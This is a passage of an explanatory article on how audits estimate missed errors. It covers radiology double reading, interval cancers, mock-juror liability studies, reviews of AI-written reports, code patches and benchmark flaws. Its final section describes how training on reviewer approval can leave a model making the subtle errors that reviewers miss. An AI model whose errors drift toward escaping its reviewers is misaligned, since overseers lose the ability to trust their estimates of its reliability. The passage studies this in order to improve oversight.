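### From 25,104 X-rays to 35 misses

Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested such a system at two Dutch hospitals, a general hospital and a cancer centre. The software came from Oxipit. A radiologist employed by the company checked the discrepancies first and picked out cases, which the hospitals' own radiologists then reviewed.

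| Stage | Chest X-rays | Share of all X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Software compared image and report | 25,104 | 100% |
| Software found a discrepancy | 5,289 | 21.1% |
| Oxipit's radiologist saw a clinically relevant miss | 47 | 0.19% |
| The hospital's radiologist agreed | 35 | 0.14% |

The 35 misses were 25 lung nodules, six small pneumothoraces (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and four consolidations (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material).

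Fewer than 1% of the software's flags identified a confirmed miss. Most of the others were false alarms or findings that didn't matter clinically. Vague reports caused some of these flags. In a sample of 529 flagged reports, 18% used phrases such as "known extensive disease", from which a language tool can't determine which abnormalities the radiologist saw.

The hospitals rejected 12 of the 47 cases for reasons that human reviewers also disagree about. In seven, the finding was not clearly there. In three, it was old and unchanged, which Oxipit's radiologist couldn't have known without the patient's earlier images. In the other two, it was not clinically relevant.

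The 0.14% miss rate may be too low, because Oxipit's radiologist reviewed all 5,289 cases in less than five hours, or about three seconds each. Topff and colleagues explain the speed by saying that most of the flags were obviously wrong. That is plausible, but readers also overlook more when real findings are rare, as in the experiment by Evans and colleagues. Radiologists may also be quick to dismiss an AI alert. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression.

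Nobody rechecked the 5,242 cases that Oxipit's radiologist dismissed. If 1% of them contained a relevant miss, the total would be 87 instead of 35. Oxipit presumably wanted its product to find more misses, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain the low count.

Here too, the miss rate depends on the denominator. The language tool found nodules in 1,224 of the reports, so the 25 missed nodules are 2% of all known ones. This is still far below the 30% from Garland's chest films, but Topff and colleagues counted only misses that could have harmed the patient. In two earlier studies they cite, 2.4% and 11.3% of the X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal contained an important missed finding. The higher of these two rates is about 80 times the overall rate in Topff and colleagues' study, and differences in definitions and in the choice of X-rays probably explain much of the gap.

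### Flags at an NHS trust

The share of flags that radiologists confirm also depends on the condition. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023) ran software over about 13,000 chest X-rays and CT scans from an NHS trust in the English Midlands. Two senior radiologists checked each of the 330 flags, and a third settled their disagreements.

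| Condition | Images | Flags | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Software's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | X-ray | 33 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| Rib fracture | X-ray | 36 | 2 | 5.6% | 50% |
| Lung nodule | CT | 109 | 10 | 9.2% | 50% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) | CT | 52 | 6 | 11.5% | 60% |
| Widened aorta | CT | 37 | 16 | 43.2% | 65% |
| Emphysema | CT | 63 | 29 | 46.0% | 50% |

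The share of confirmed flags can be low even if the image program is good. The patients were mostly outpatients, who rarely have a pneumothorax, so there may have been none to find. For nodules, the language tool was a bigger problem. It caused 65 of the 109 flags by failing to recognise that a radiologist who wrote "lesion" or "metastases" had reported the nodule. Without those 65, radiologists would have confirmed 10 of 44 flags, or 23%.

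Bhatia and colleagues found missed emphysema in 0.92% of the CT scans and lower rates for everything else. They concluded that their radiologists missed far less than the usual 3–5%. This doesn't follow, because they compared the rate for each condition separately with a figure that covers every kind of error. The manufacturer had also set the software to catch only 50–65% of abnormalities, to limit false alarms.

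The radiologists confirmed 61 missed findings on 3,142 CT scans. Dividing the count for each condition by the software's sensitivity for that condition gives a rough total of 113 missed findings, or 3.6 per 100 scans. Bhatia and colleagues had thought their miss rate was below the range that this figure falls in. The true figure would be higher if the software was worse at detecting the abnormalities that radiologists had missed. Most of the 61 confirmed findings were emphysema or widened aortas, and the researchers considered none of them clinically significant.

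A narrower audit wastes less of the reviewers' time. Topff and colleagues describe an audit by Cavallo and colleagues that looked only for unreported nodules larger than 6 millimetres on emergency CT scans. The software flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists corrected the reports for 34 of those 50.

### Emboli that both the radiologist and the software missed

All these audits ignore the cases where software and report agree, which makes both look more sensitive than they are. Suppose that the radiologist and the software both find a abnormalities, only the radiologist finds b, only the software finds c, and both miss d. Then

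radiologist's true sensitivity = (a + b) / (a + b + c + d)

but an audit that checks only disagreements calculates

apparent sensitivity = (a + b) / (a + b + c)

The radiologist's apparent sensitivity, like the software's, is too high whenever d is above zero. The two imaginary colleagues, who each found 70 of 100 abnormal films, with nine missed by both, would each appear to have a sensitivity of 77%.

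Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, used this design on the CT scans of 3,316 patients with suspected pulmonary embolism. When the radiologist's report and Aidoc's software agreed, the researchers accepted their answer as correct. Experts examined only the 95 scans on which the report and the software disagreed. By this standard, 717 patients had an embolism. The radiologists missed 60 of these cases (8.4%) and the software missed 23 (3.2%).

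The study counted no emboli as missed by both the radiologists and the software, because nobody reread the 2,588 scans that both had called negative. If 1% of those scans contained an embolism, the radiologists' sensitivity would fall from 91.6% to 88.4%, and the software's from 96.8% to 93.4%. Both probably missed some of the same emboli, because most of those that only one of them found were in the smallest branches of the arteries, where both had trouble.

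Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge this but say it doesn't affect the comparison between the software and the radiologists. They are nearly right, because the software found 37 more emboli than the radiologists did, and an embolus that both missed doesn't change that difference. But a hospital can't learn from the study how many emboli would still go unreported if it used both.

Wiklund, Medson and Elf (2022), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer*, reviewed every image instead. They took 1,892 CT scans of Swedish cancer patients, none of whom was having the scan because of a suspected embolism, and a radiologist read them all again before the software, also from Aidoc, analysed them. There were emboli on 75 scans, and the original reports mentioned only 16. The software found 68. All seven that it missed were also missing from the reports, so an audit limited to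 disagreements would never have found them:

| | All scans reviewed | Only disagreements reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with an embolus | 75 | 68 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 21% | 24% |
| Software's sensitivity | 91% | 100% |

The usual audit would have found no misses by the software. Finding its seven misses required rereading about 1,820 scans that both the radiologists and the software had read as negative, or 260 scans for each missed embolus, which is why few audits do it. The count of 75 may still be too low, because only one radiologist reviewed most of the scans.

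The radiologists in Sweden missed 79% of the emboli and those in the Dutch study missed about 8%, but their tasks were too different for these rates to compare their skill directly. The Dutch radiologists were looking for emboli on scans designed to show them, while the Swedish radiologists were checking on a cancer. More than half of the emboli unreported in Sweden extended into larger arteries, so small clots don't explain all the misses. Wiklund and colleagues think the radiologists hadn't searched the arteries systematically. An audit's miss rate therefore depends heavily on whether the requesting doctor had asked about the finding.

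### AI readings of mammograms before interval cancers

Studying interval cancers can avoid this problem, because they are diagnosed later even if both the radiologists and the software missed them. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) wondered in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* whether software, which doesn't know the outcome, could classify interval cancers "free from hindsight bias".

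Researchers ran an AI program on the last screening mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancer. The program scores each examination from 1 to 10, and about a tenth of all screening mammograms get each score. It gave the top score to 143 of the 429 (33%). Two radiologists who knew about the cancers judged that the cancer was at least faintly visible in 96 of these 143. The program had marked the right place in 83 of those 96, or 19% of all 429.

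Later studies used other programs or newer versions. In 2024, Muzna Nanaa and her colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested AI on 514 interval cancers and about 1,500 normal mammograms, as AuntMinnieEurope reported in *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers*. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 interval cancers in Switzerland. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) covers 46 from To-Be 2, the successor to the Bergen tomosynthesis trial.

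| Study | Threshold for a flag | Interval cancers flagged | Flagged in the right place | Women without cancer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lång and colleagues | Score of 10 | 33% | 19%, counting only visible cancers | About 10% |
| Nanaa and colleagues | 96% specificity | 23.5% | About 18% | 4% |
| | 89% specificity | 35.2% | About 26% | 11% |
| Subelack and colleagues | Score of 50 out of 100 | 25% | Not measured | 13.4% |
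| Moshina and colleagues | Score of 8 out of 10 | 59% | 35% | No controls |

The last column matters most for an audit. Interval cancers follow about 2 in every 1,000 screening examinations. At a specificity of 96%, Nanaa's program would flag about 110 healthy women for each interval cancer it marked in the right place. At 89%, it would find more of the cancers but flag about 210 healthy women for each one.

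Subelack and colleagues made the most informative comparison. Three radiologists first read the 119 mammograms mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing where the cancers were, and classed 37 as potentially missed. The software gave a score of 50 or more to 51% of these 37 and to 13.4% of the other 82, which matches the manufacturer's figure for women without cancer. At this threshold, there is no sign that the software detected cancers that the radiologists couldn't see. Subelack and colleagues are more optimistic, and 82 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect (the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 22%).

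Even among the 37 women, the screening programme had discussed 23 at the time and sent 15 of those for further tests, which didn't find the cancer. These cases were not misses in the ordinary sense, because a radiologist had already raised the suspicion that an AI flag would have repeated.

In the Norwegian study, reviewers who knew where the tumours were classed eight of the 46 cancers as missed, and the software had marked the right place on five of them. It had also marked the wrong place on 11 of the 46 mammograms. If the scores are distributed as they were in Lång's study, about 30% of all women would get an 8 or higher, so a correct mark at that threshold is weaker evidence than it looks. The software correctly marked one of the 19 cancers that had nothing suspicious on the earlier images.

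Newer software may make little difference here. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a new version of the program that Lång and colleagues used gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

### A randomised trial that counts interval cancers

A correct mark from the AI helps a woman only if a radiologist acts on it. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning almost 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted the interval cancers in both groups.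 Counting interval cancers includes those that both the software and the radiologists missed, and it doesn't require deciding who was right when they disagreed.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer reported the 12% difference as a reduction. According to The ASCO Post, the data are consistent with anything from 0.70 fewer per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

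Sensitivity, the share of all cancers found at or between screenings that screening detected, was significantly higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

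AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers occurred per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would presumably have gone undetected until the next screening or later, and some might never have caused symptoms. The confidence intervals are wide, but these figures suggest that interval cancers are only a small part of what double reading misses. The To-Be 1 review suggested the same.

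The same review covers two other large prospective studies, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM. It compares them by the number of cancers detected, which doesn't show how many cancers all the readers missed.

### Should a radiologist have seen what the software marked?

Suppose a program that rarely marks normal images marks the exact spot on an old mammogram where a tumour later appeared. The mark is good evidence that the image contained a sign of the tumour, but much weaker evidence that a competent radiologist would have recalled the woman for further tests.

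Radiologists are supposed to dismiss most of these marks. Lång and colleagues note that only about 44 in 1,000 mammograms with the top score show a cancer. They add that recalling every woman with that score would mean recalling 10% of all women, whereas Swedish programmes recall about 3%. They also cite a study in which radiologists did not recall some women whose cancers the software had marked correctly.

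Whether the AI flags a cancer also depends on the program's threshold, which has nothing to do with the radiologist. Nanaa's program flagged 181 of the 514 interval cancers at one threshold and 121 at the other. If a flag proved a miss, the choice of threshold alone would change the number of radiologists' errors by 60.

Hindsight can still affect the process. The software isn't given the outcome, but the people who judge whether its mark matches the tumour know it. They could also choose a threshold after seeing the results, which researchers can prevent by fixing the threshold in advance.

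An AI flag is more useful for choosing which images need a closer look. A hospital could remove the AI's mark and show the image to a blinded panel like the one suggested for malpractice cases.

### How mock jurors treat an AI flag

Courts may not make this distinction. Brady quotes Leonard Berlin's warning that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a radiologist for missing an abnormality they can see themselves. A coloured AI mark makes a tumour very easy for jurors to see.

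Two experiments have measured how people judge radiologists who disagreed with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about lawsuits over missed findings. In one of the cases, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed:

| What the participants read | Sided with the patient |
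|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and they learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The patient was the same each time, and the radiologist made the same mistake. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

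The second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, used the same brain bleed, and the AI flagged it every time. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient, but 74.7% is 41% higher than 52.9%.

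The reaction also appears outside the United States and among physicians. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a doctor whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, German physicians rated rejecting its advice as less reasonable than accepting it (5.3 against 6.0 on a seven-point scale), and American and German laypeople agreed. However, this case concerned treatment, and a doctor who rejected the advice also departed from standard care.

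All these participants read short written cases alone, while real jurors hear experts and argue with one another. In each experiment, the doctor could also have followed the AI's advice, whereas an audit flags the image only after the radiologist has signed the report. It would be unfair to blame a radiologist for ignoring a flag that didn't exist yet, but jurors might still take the flag as proof that the abnormality was obvious, a possibility none of the three experiments tested.

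Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, worries that the consequences of disagreeing with AI will push radiologists to agree with it, and that patients will have unnecessary tests as a result. Audits could add to this pressure and create a new risk for reviewers. The Dutch system left a record of 5,242 flags that one radiologist had dismissed in about three seconds each. If one of those patients turned out to have cancer, a lawyer could ask why the radiologist had spent only three seconds on the flag. The reviewer's best defence might be to tell jurors the AI's error rate, as this worked with the mock jurors. More than 99% of the flags in the Dutch study did not lead to a confirmed miss.

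## Applying the methods to audits of AI outputs

AI can also write the first report, which a radiologist then checks. A hospital that does this needs to know how many of the AI's mistakes its radiologists miss. Companies whose staff approve AI-written code or AI-written answers to patients have the same problem. Neither hospitals nor companies can see the missed errors directly, because whoever approved an output thought it was fine.

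### Radiologists marking AI-written reports

The study closest to an audit of AI outputs is *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). It used 600 examinations from the Mayo Clinic, each with its original report and one by MAIRA-X, an AI model from Microsoft and the clinic. Two senior radiologists and one trainee compared each report with the images and marked errors, without knowing whether a colleague or the AI had written it. They called an error critical if it could endanger the patient or lead to mistakes in care.

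| Reports with | AI-written | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| An omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| A wrong sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| A critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| A critical error that senior radiologists confirmed | 3.1% | 1.2% |

The same reviewers found something wrong with 20.6% of the model's reports and 15.4% of the reports that radiologists had written, so the model did worse by only about five percentage points. Without the radiologists' reports, we would read the 20.6% as the model's error rate. Some of the 15.4% are presumably real mistakes and others are false alarms, but we can compare the two rates without separating them, as long as reviewers are equally strict with both sets of reports.

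Reviewers marked 671 sentences or omissions as errors, but in 82% of these only one of the three reviewers saw a problem. The three most senior radiologists therefore reviewed every case in which anyone had marked a critical error, and decided by majority which errors to keep. The critical error rate fell by similar amounts for both kinds of report, which suggests that reviewers had raised about as many false alarms on each. AI reports had critical errors about 1.5 times as often as the originals before this step and about 2.6 times as often after it. Sharma and colleagues call the initial rates "comparable", but false alarms made the relative difference look smaller. The senior radiologists could not add critical errors that all three reviewers had missed.

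Most of the model's extra errors were omissions, which are hard to catch in an audit because nothing in the report draws attention to them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI tools. Together the tools found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may not fail in the same way, but a radiologist who reads a fluent draft before searching the image probably also has trouble noticing what the draft leaves out.

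Two other comparisons include reports by doctors. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a larger chest X-ray study with 8,580 ratings for each kind of report. In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, Harrabi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a blinded review of reports on angiograms, X-ray videos of the heart's arteries.

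| Study | Verdict | AI-written | Written by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | No changes needed | 79.4% | 84.5% |
| Chest X-ray study in the systematic review | Acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Harrabi and colleagues | Clinically usable | 76% | 88% |

In these studies, reviewers rejected between 12% and 27% of doctors' reports. If a hospital reviewed only its AI reports, it would attribute every rejection to the AI, including those that a doctor's report would also have received.

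The reviewers who check the AI reports should also check the human-written controls. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* covers two earlier models with similar error rates. Radiologists found 0.29 clinically significant errors per report by Flamingo-CXR, compared with 0.10 in the original reports. For Google's Med-PaLM M, radiologists found 0.25 to 0.29 errors per report, which was close to an earlier figure for human-written reports. That earlier figure came from different radiologists, who may have been stricter, so the comparison may make Med-PaLM M look better than it is.

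Agreement between reviewers varies widely across studies. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists put AI-written chest X-ray reports into the same risk category 55% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. In *RadJEPA* (2026), two clinical reviewers of 500 AI-written reports agreed almost perfectly. Part of the difference arises because *RadJEPA* used a version of kappa that gives credit for near-agreement. The same version raises the *TransXplainRRG* figure to 0.45, still far below *RadJEPA*'s. On another question, the two *TransXplainRRG* radiologists gave every case the same label. They agreed 100% of the time, but kappa is undefined there because the agreement expected by chance was also 100%.

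### Doctors grading chatbots and programmers judging code

An AI-written radiology report can be compared with the image, but a chatbot's answer to a health question often has no such reference, so doctors have to judge whether it is good enough. HealthBench, which OpenAI built to test such answers, includes a large set of these judgements, each recording whether a physician thought an answer met a written criterion.

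Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Nearly all of the 29,511 cases had only two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random in that proportion would have disagreed on about 35% of cases, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. HealthBench's developers reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, lower than the 77.5% found here, presumably because they calculated it differently.

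Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would hardly have reduced disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or to how a particular physician reacted to it. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement changed by only 0.06 percentage points. In RADPEER, by contrast, some of the variation in scores may come from some reviewers being stricter than others.

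When a conversation was ambiguous or left out context, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as for a clear case. Questions that medicine has not settled produced no more disagreement than clear ones. An audit should therefore give its reviewers whatever background the user supplied, but most of the disagreement would remain, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

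A computer can run code, but programmers also disagree about whether code is acceptable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) (METR, 2026). It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

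The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and unlike a human programmer, they could not revise a patch after feedback.

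METR's adjustment is sensible but incomplete. It accounts for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad patches that they accept, because the study included no patches known to be bad. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad patches, the Rogan-Gladen correction would adjust the 34% model's score to 41%, not 50%. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the same model's score between 43% and 63%. METR acknowledges that its confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

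### A second audit of expert-checked problems

METR took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that companies have widely used to measure AI models. Each problem comes with automated tests, and a solution counts as correct if it passes them. Experts had approved all the problems, and a second group of experts then found faults in many, so the set is useful here even though the problems are not AI outputs.

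OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems. The engineers were supposed to remove problems with unclear descriptions and problems whose tests would reject a correct solution. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a new audit of 138 of the 500 problems that had passed the first review. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they found.

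At least 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82, were flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for, and 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and a test that rejects correct solutions is an obvious reason for repeated failure. The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the set, so the audit alone establishes flaws in about 16% of it (82 of 500). A review of interval cancers is similarly limited to patients for whom something went wrong.

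The other 362 problems may also contain flaws, but OpenAI reported no rate for them. If one in ten were flawed, about 24% of the full set would be flawed. A model's success on a problem doesn't prove that the tests are fair, because the model may have seen the answer during training. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible to solve. Reviewing a random sample of the 362 would have shown how common flaws are among them. It would also have served as a control, because reviewers might have expected to find faults in problems that a strong model kept failing.

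In a small check of its own, METR found far fewer faults. Its maintainers looked at AI patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid patch on only one (3.7%). With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR also checked only whether the tests had rejected a valid patch by one of its models, while OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests could reject a valid solution at all, and did so on problems where this was more likely.

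OpenAI advised developers to switch to another set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software flagged 286 of the set's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the set), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both groups reviewed only the flagged tasks, so both figures omit any broken tasks among the other 445.

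### A worked audit of 500 accepted outputs

Suppose a company wants to know how many of the thousands of AI-written answers its staff have approved contain a significant error. It draws 500 approved answers at random and mixes in 100 that it knows to be wrong and 100 that it knows to be correct. Reviewers then check all 700 without knowing which group each answer came from.

| Outputs | Number | Flagged as wrong |
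|---|---|---|
| Accepted by staff | 500 | 60 |
| Known to be wrong | 100 | 60 |
| Known to be correct | 100 | 8 |

The raw error rate is 60 out of 500, or 12%. But the reviewers caught only 60% of the outputs known to be wrong, and they flagged 8% of those known to be correct. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives

(0.12 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.52 = 7.7%

That would mean about 38 of the 500 accepted outputs were wrong. The reviewers would have caught 23 of them and missed 15, and the other 37 flags would be false alarms.

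The 7.7% estimate is right only if reviewers also catch 60% of real errors, and they may catch far fewer. Someone has already checked each accepted output, so most of the obvious errors are gone. In Stockholm, the bleeds that the first radiologist had missed were also harder for AI to find. If the company's reviewers catch 30% of real errors, the estimate becomes 0.04 / 0.22, or 18%. About 91 of the 500 outputs would then be wrong, and the reviewers would have caught about 27 of them.

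To find out whether the true error rate across all 500 outputs is 7.7% or 18%, the company could recheck some of the 440 that the reviewers passed. About 15 of these would be wrong at the lower rate and 64 at the higher. The company could take 100 of them at random and check them much more thoroughly, for example by tracing every claim to its source. It should expect to find three or four errors at the lower rate and 14 or 15 at the higher. Sending the 60 flagged outputs to a panel of experts would not show which rate is right, because even a perfect panel would confirm 23 errors at the lower rate and 27 at the higher, and that difference is too small to detect with so few outputs.

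Chance also has a large effect. Even if the 60% is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the 7.7% estimate runs from zero to about 19%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 100 known-correct outputs. The estimate would be 12.7% if the reviewers had flagged five of these instead of eight, and 2.0% if they had flagged 11.

If the company has extra money for the audit, it would do better to add 900 known-correct outputs, which would narrow the interval to roughly 1% to 14%. Checking 5,000 accepted outputs instead of 500 would take five times as much extra reviewing, and the interval would still run from zero to about 17%.

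### Blinding, controls and criteria

A blinded audit of AI outputs has to hide two earlier verdicts from the auditor, the staff member's approval and the AI's own answer. The company can remove the approval from the file, but the answer is harder to hide because the auditor is reviewing it. A radiologist who checks an AI-written report is not doing a blinded second read, because they have already read one interpretation of the image.

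Seeing the AI's answer first can strongly affect a reader's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The researchers had made up the suggestions and built trust by making the first ten correct, so the effect in ordinary work could be smaller.

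The best way to keep the AI's answer from influencing reviewers is to have them write down their own answer first. That takes as much work as doing the task without AI, so a company might do it for only a small random sample. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI used a version that took less work, in which engineers formed their own judgement of a task before they read the software's analysis of it.

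Reviewers also shouldn't know what happened after an output was accepted. If they know that a customer complained or a program crashed, hindsight will make the mistake look more obvious than it was. The company may also want a review that takes the outcome into account, to learn how the mistake happened, but it should keep the two results separate.

Controls are difficult to make. The usual way to get outputs that are known to be wrong is to plant errors in good ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers gave AI reviewers four versions of each scientific paper, one clean and three with planted errors. The clean version shows how often a reviewer raises false alarms about the same paper. The researchers caution that their planted errors may not resemble natural ones.

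Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, show another problem with planted errors. They had an AI rewrite CT reports and insert up to seven errors in each, all meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists compared the altered reports with the originals without knowing which errors were planted. Of the errors the radiologists recorded, they rated only 29% as significant. If the company's reviewers pass 40 of its 100 wrong outputs, they may have noticed some of the errors and decided they didn't matter. The company would then underestimate its reviewers' sensitivity and overestimate its error rate.

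Planted errors that are too easy to spot overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 reports, and less experienced radiologists caught 80.0%. But the planted errors included spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right, some of which a reader can spot without looking at the image. Real errors that a first reviewer missed and someone later found would probably make better controls. That sample would still be biased, because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

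Auditors also benefit from knowing how an output that took no skill would score. Corbière and colleagues used software to compare AI-written reports with the radiologists' own. On one collection of chest X-rays, the best model made 0.37 significant errors per report, barely fewer than the 0.38 in a fixed text that described every patient as normal. The fixed text scored well because most of the patients were healthy. On CT scans, most models did worse than the fixed text.

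Before the review begins, a company should write down what counts as an error. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, the kappa between pairs of readers who looked for errors in reports ranged from 0.02 to 0.66. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists who used a detailed list of error types reached a kappa of 0.78 at one centre and 0.85 at the other. The two studies also used different reports and readers, so the list may explain only part of the gap. The HealthBench physicians also had written criteria, but they still disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases.

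Audit criteria should separate whether an output is wrong from whether the error matters. In the *RadMatch* study, agreement among radiologists was 0.69 when they counted all the errors in a report but only 0.40 when they counted the significant ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If reviewers record both judgments, a later reader can apply a different threshold without repeating the audit.

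The company should also publish how often its reviewers disagreed, because the rule for combining their judgements can change the error count several-fold. In the MAIRA-X study, at least one of the three reviewing radiologists objected to 369 sentences or omissions in the AI reports, but two or more objected to only 74 of them. Counting every objection as an error therefore gives five times as many errors as requiring a majority. Some of the 295 lone objections were probably false alarms, but others may have been real errors that the other two radiologists overlooked and a majority rule would exclude.

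### Where the comparison with radiology breaks down

Radiologists eventually learn about some of the tumours they miss, even when two readers missed the same one, because an untreated tumour keeps growing. Many AI outputs have no equivalent of an interval cancer, so an error that every reviewer overlooks could stay hidden permanently. For example, if an AI leaves an important clause out of a contract summary, the client may never find out, or may learn of the clause years later without connecting the resulting loss to the summary.

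Comparing AI outputs with human work doesn't fully replace checking them against a later diagnosis. Corbière and colleagues treat the radiologist's report as correct, but they admit that an AI finding missing from it may be a real abnormality that the radiologist omitted. The comparison would then wrongly count that finding as an overcall. Later scans or biopsies could settle such cases, but for a contract summary or a piece of advice there is often no later result to check against.

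Other AI outputs are easier to check than an X-ray. A computer can run a program thousands of times or verify each step of a formal proof without getting tired or deferring to a senior colleague. Companies should use such checks wherever they exist, but people still have to decide what to check. In SWE-bench Verified, some tests rejected correct solutions, and the maintainers in METR's study would have turned down many patches that passed the tests. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is proved, but a person still has to check that it is the theorem the user needed.

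The most worrying difference from radiology is that an AI model can change in response to its reviewers. Developers often train models to produce answers that people approve of. If a reviewer doesn't notice an error, the wrong answer gets the same approval as a right one, so training doesn't discourage the error. Errors that reviewers do notice should become rarer, so the model would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers would miss a larger share of them. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

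Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are wrong. Half of these errors are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other half are subtle, and reviewers catch 30% of them, so they catch 60% of all errors. Training then removes four fifths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. This leaves 6% of outputs wrong, and reviewers catch only 40% of the remaining errors.

| | Before training | After training |
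|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong | 10% | 6% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 60% | 40% |
| Estimate if the company assumes 60% | 10% | 4% |

If we set aside false alarms, a company that still assumed its reviewers caught 60% of errors would estimate an error rate of 4%. It would conclude that training had removed 60% of the errors, when training had actually removed 40%.

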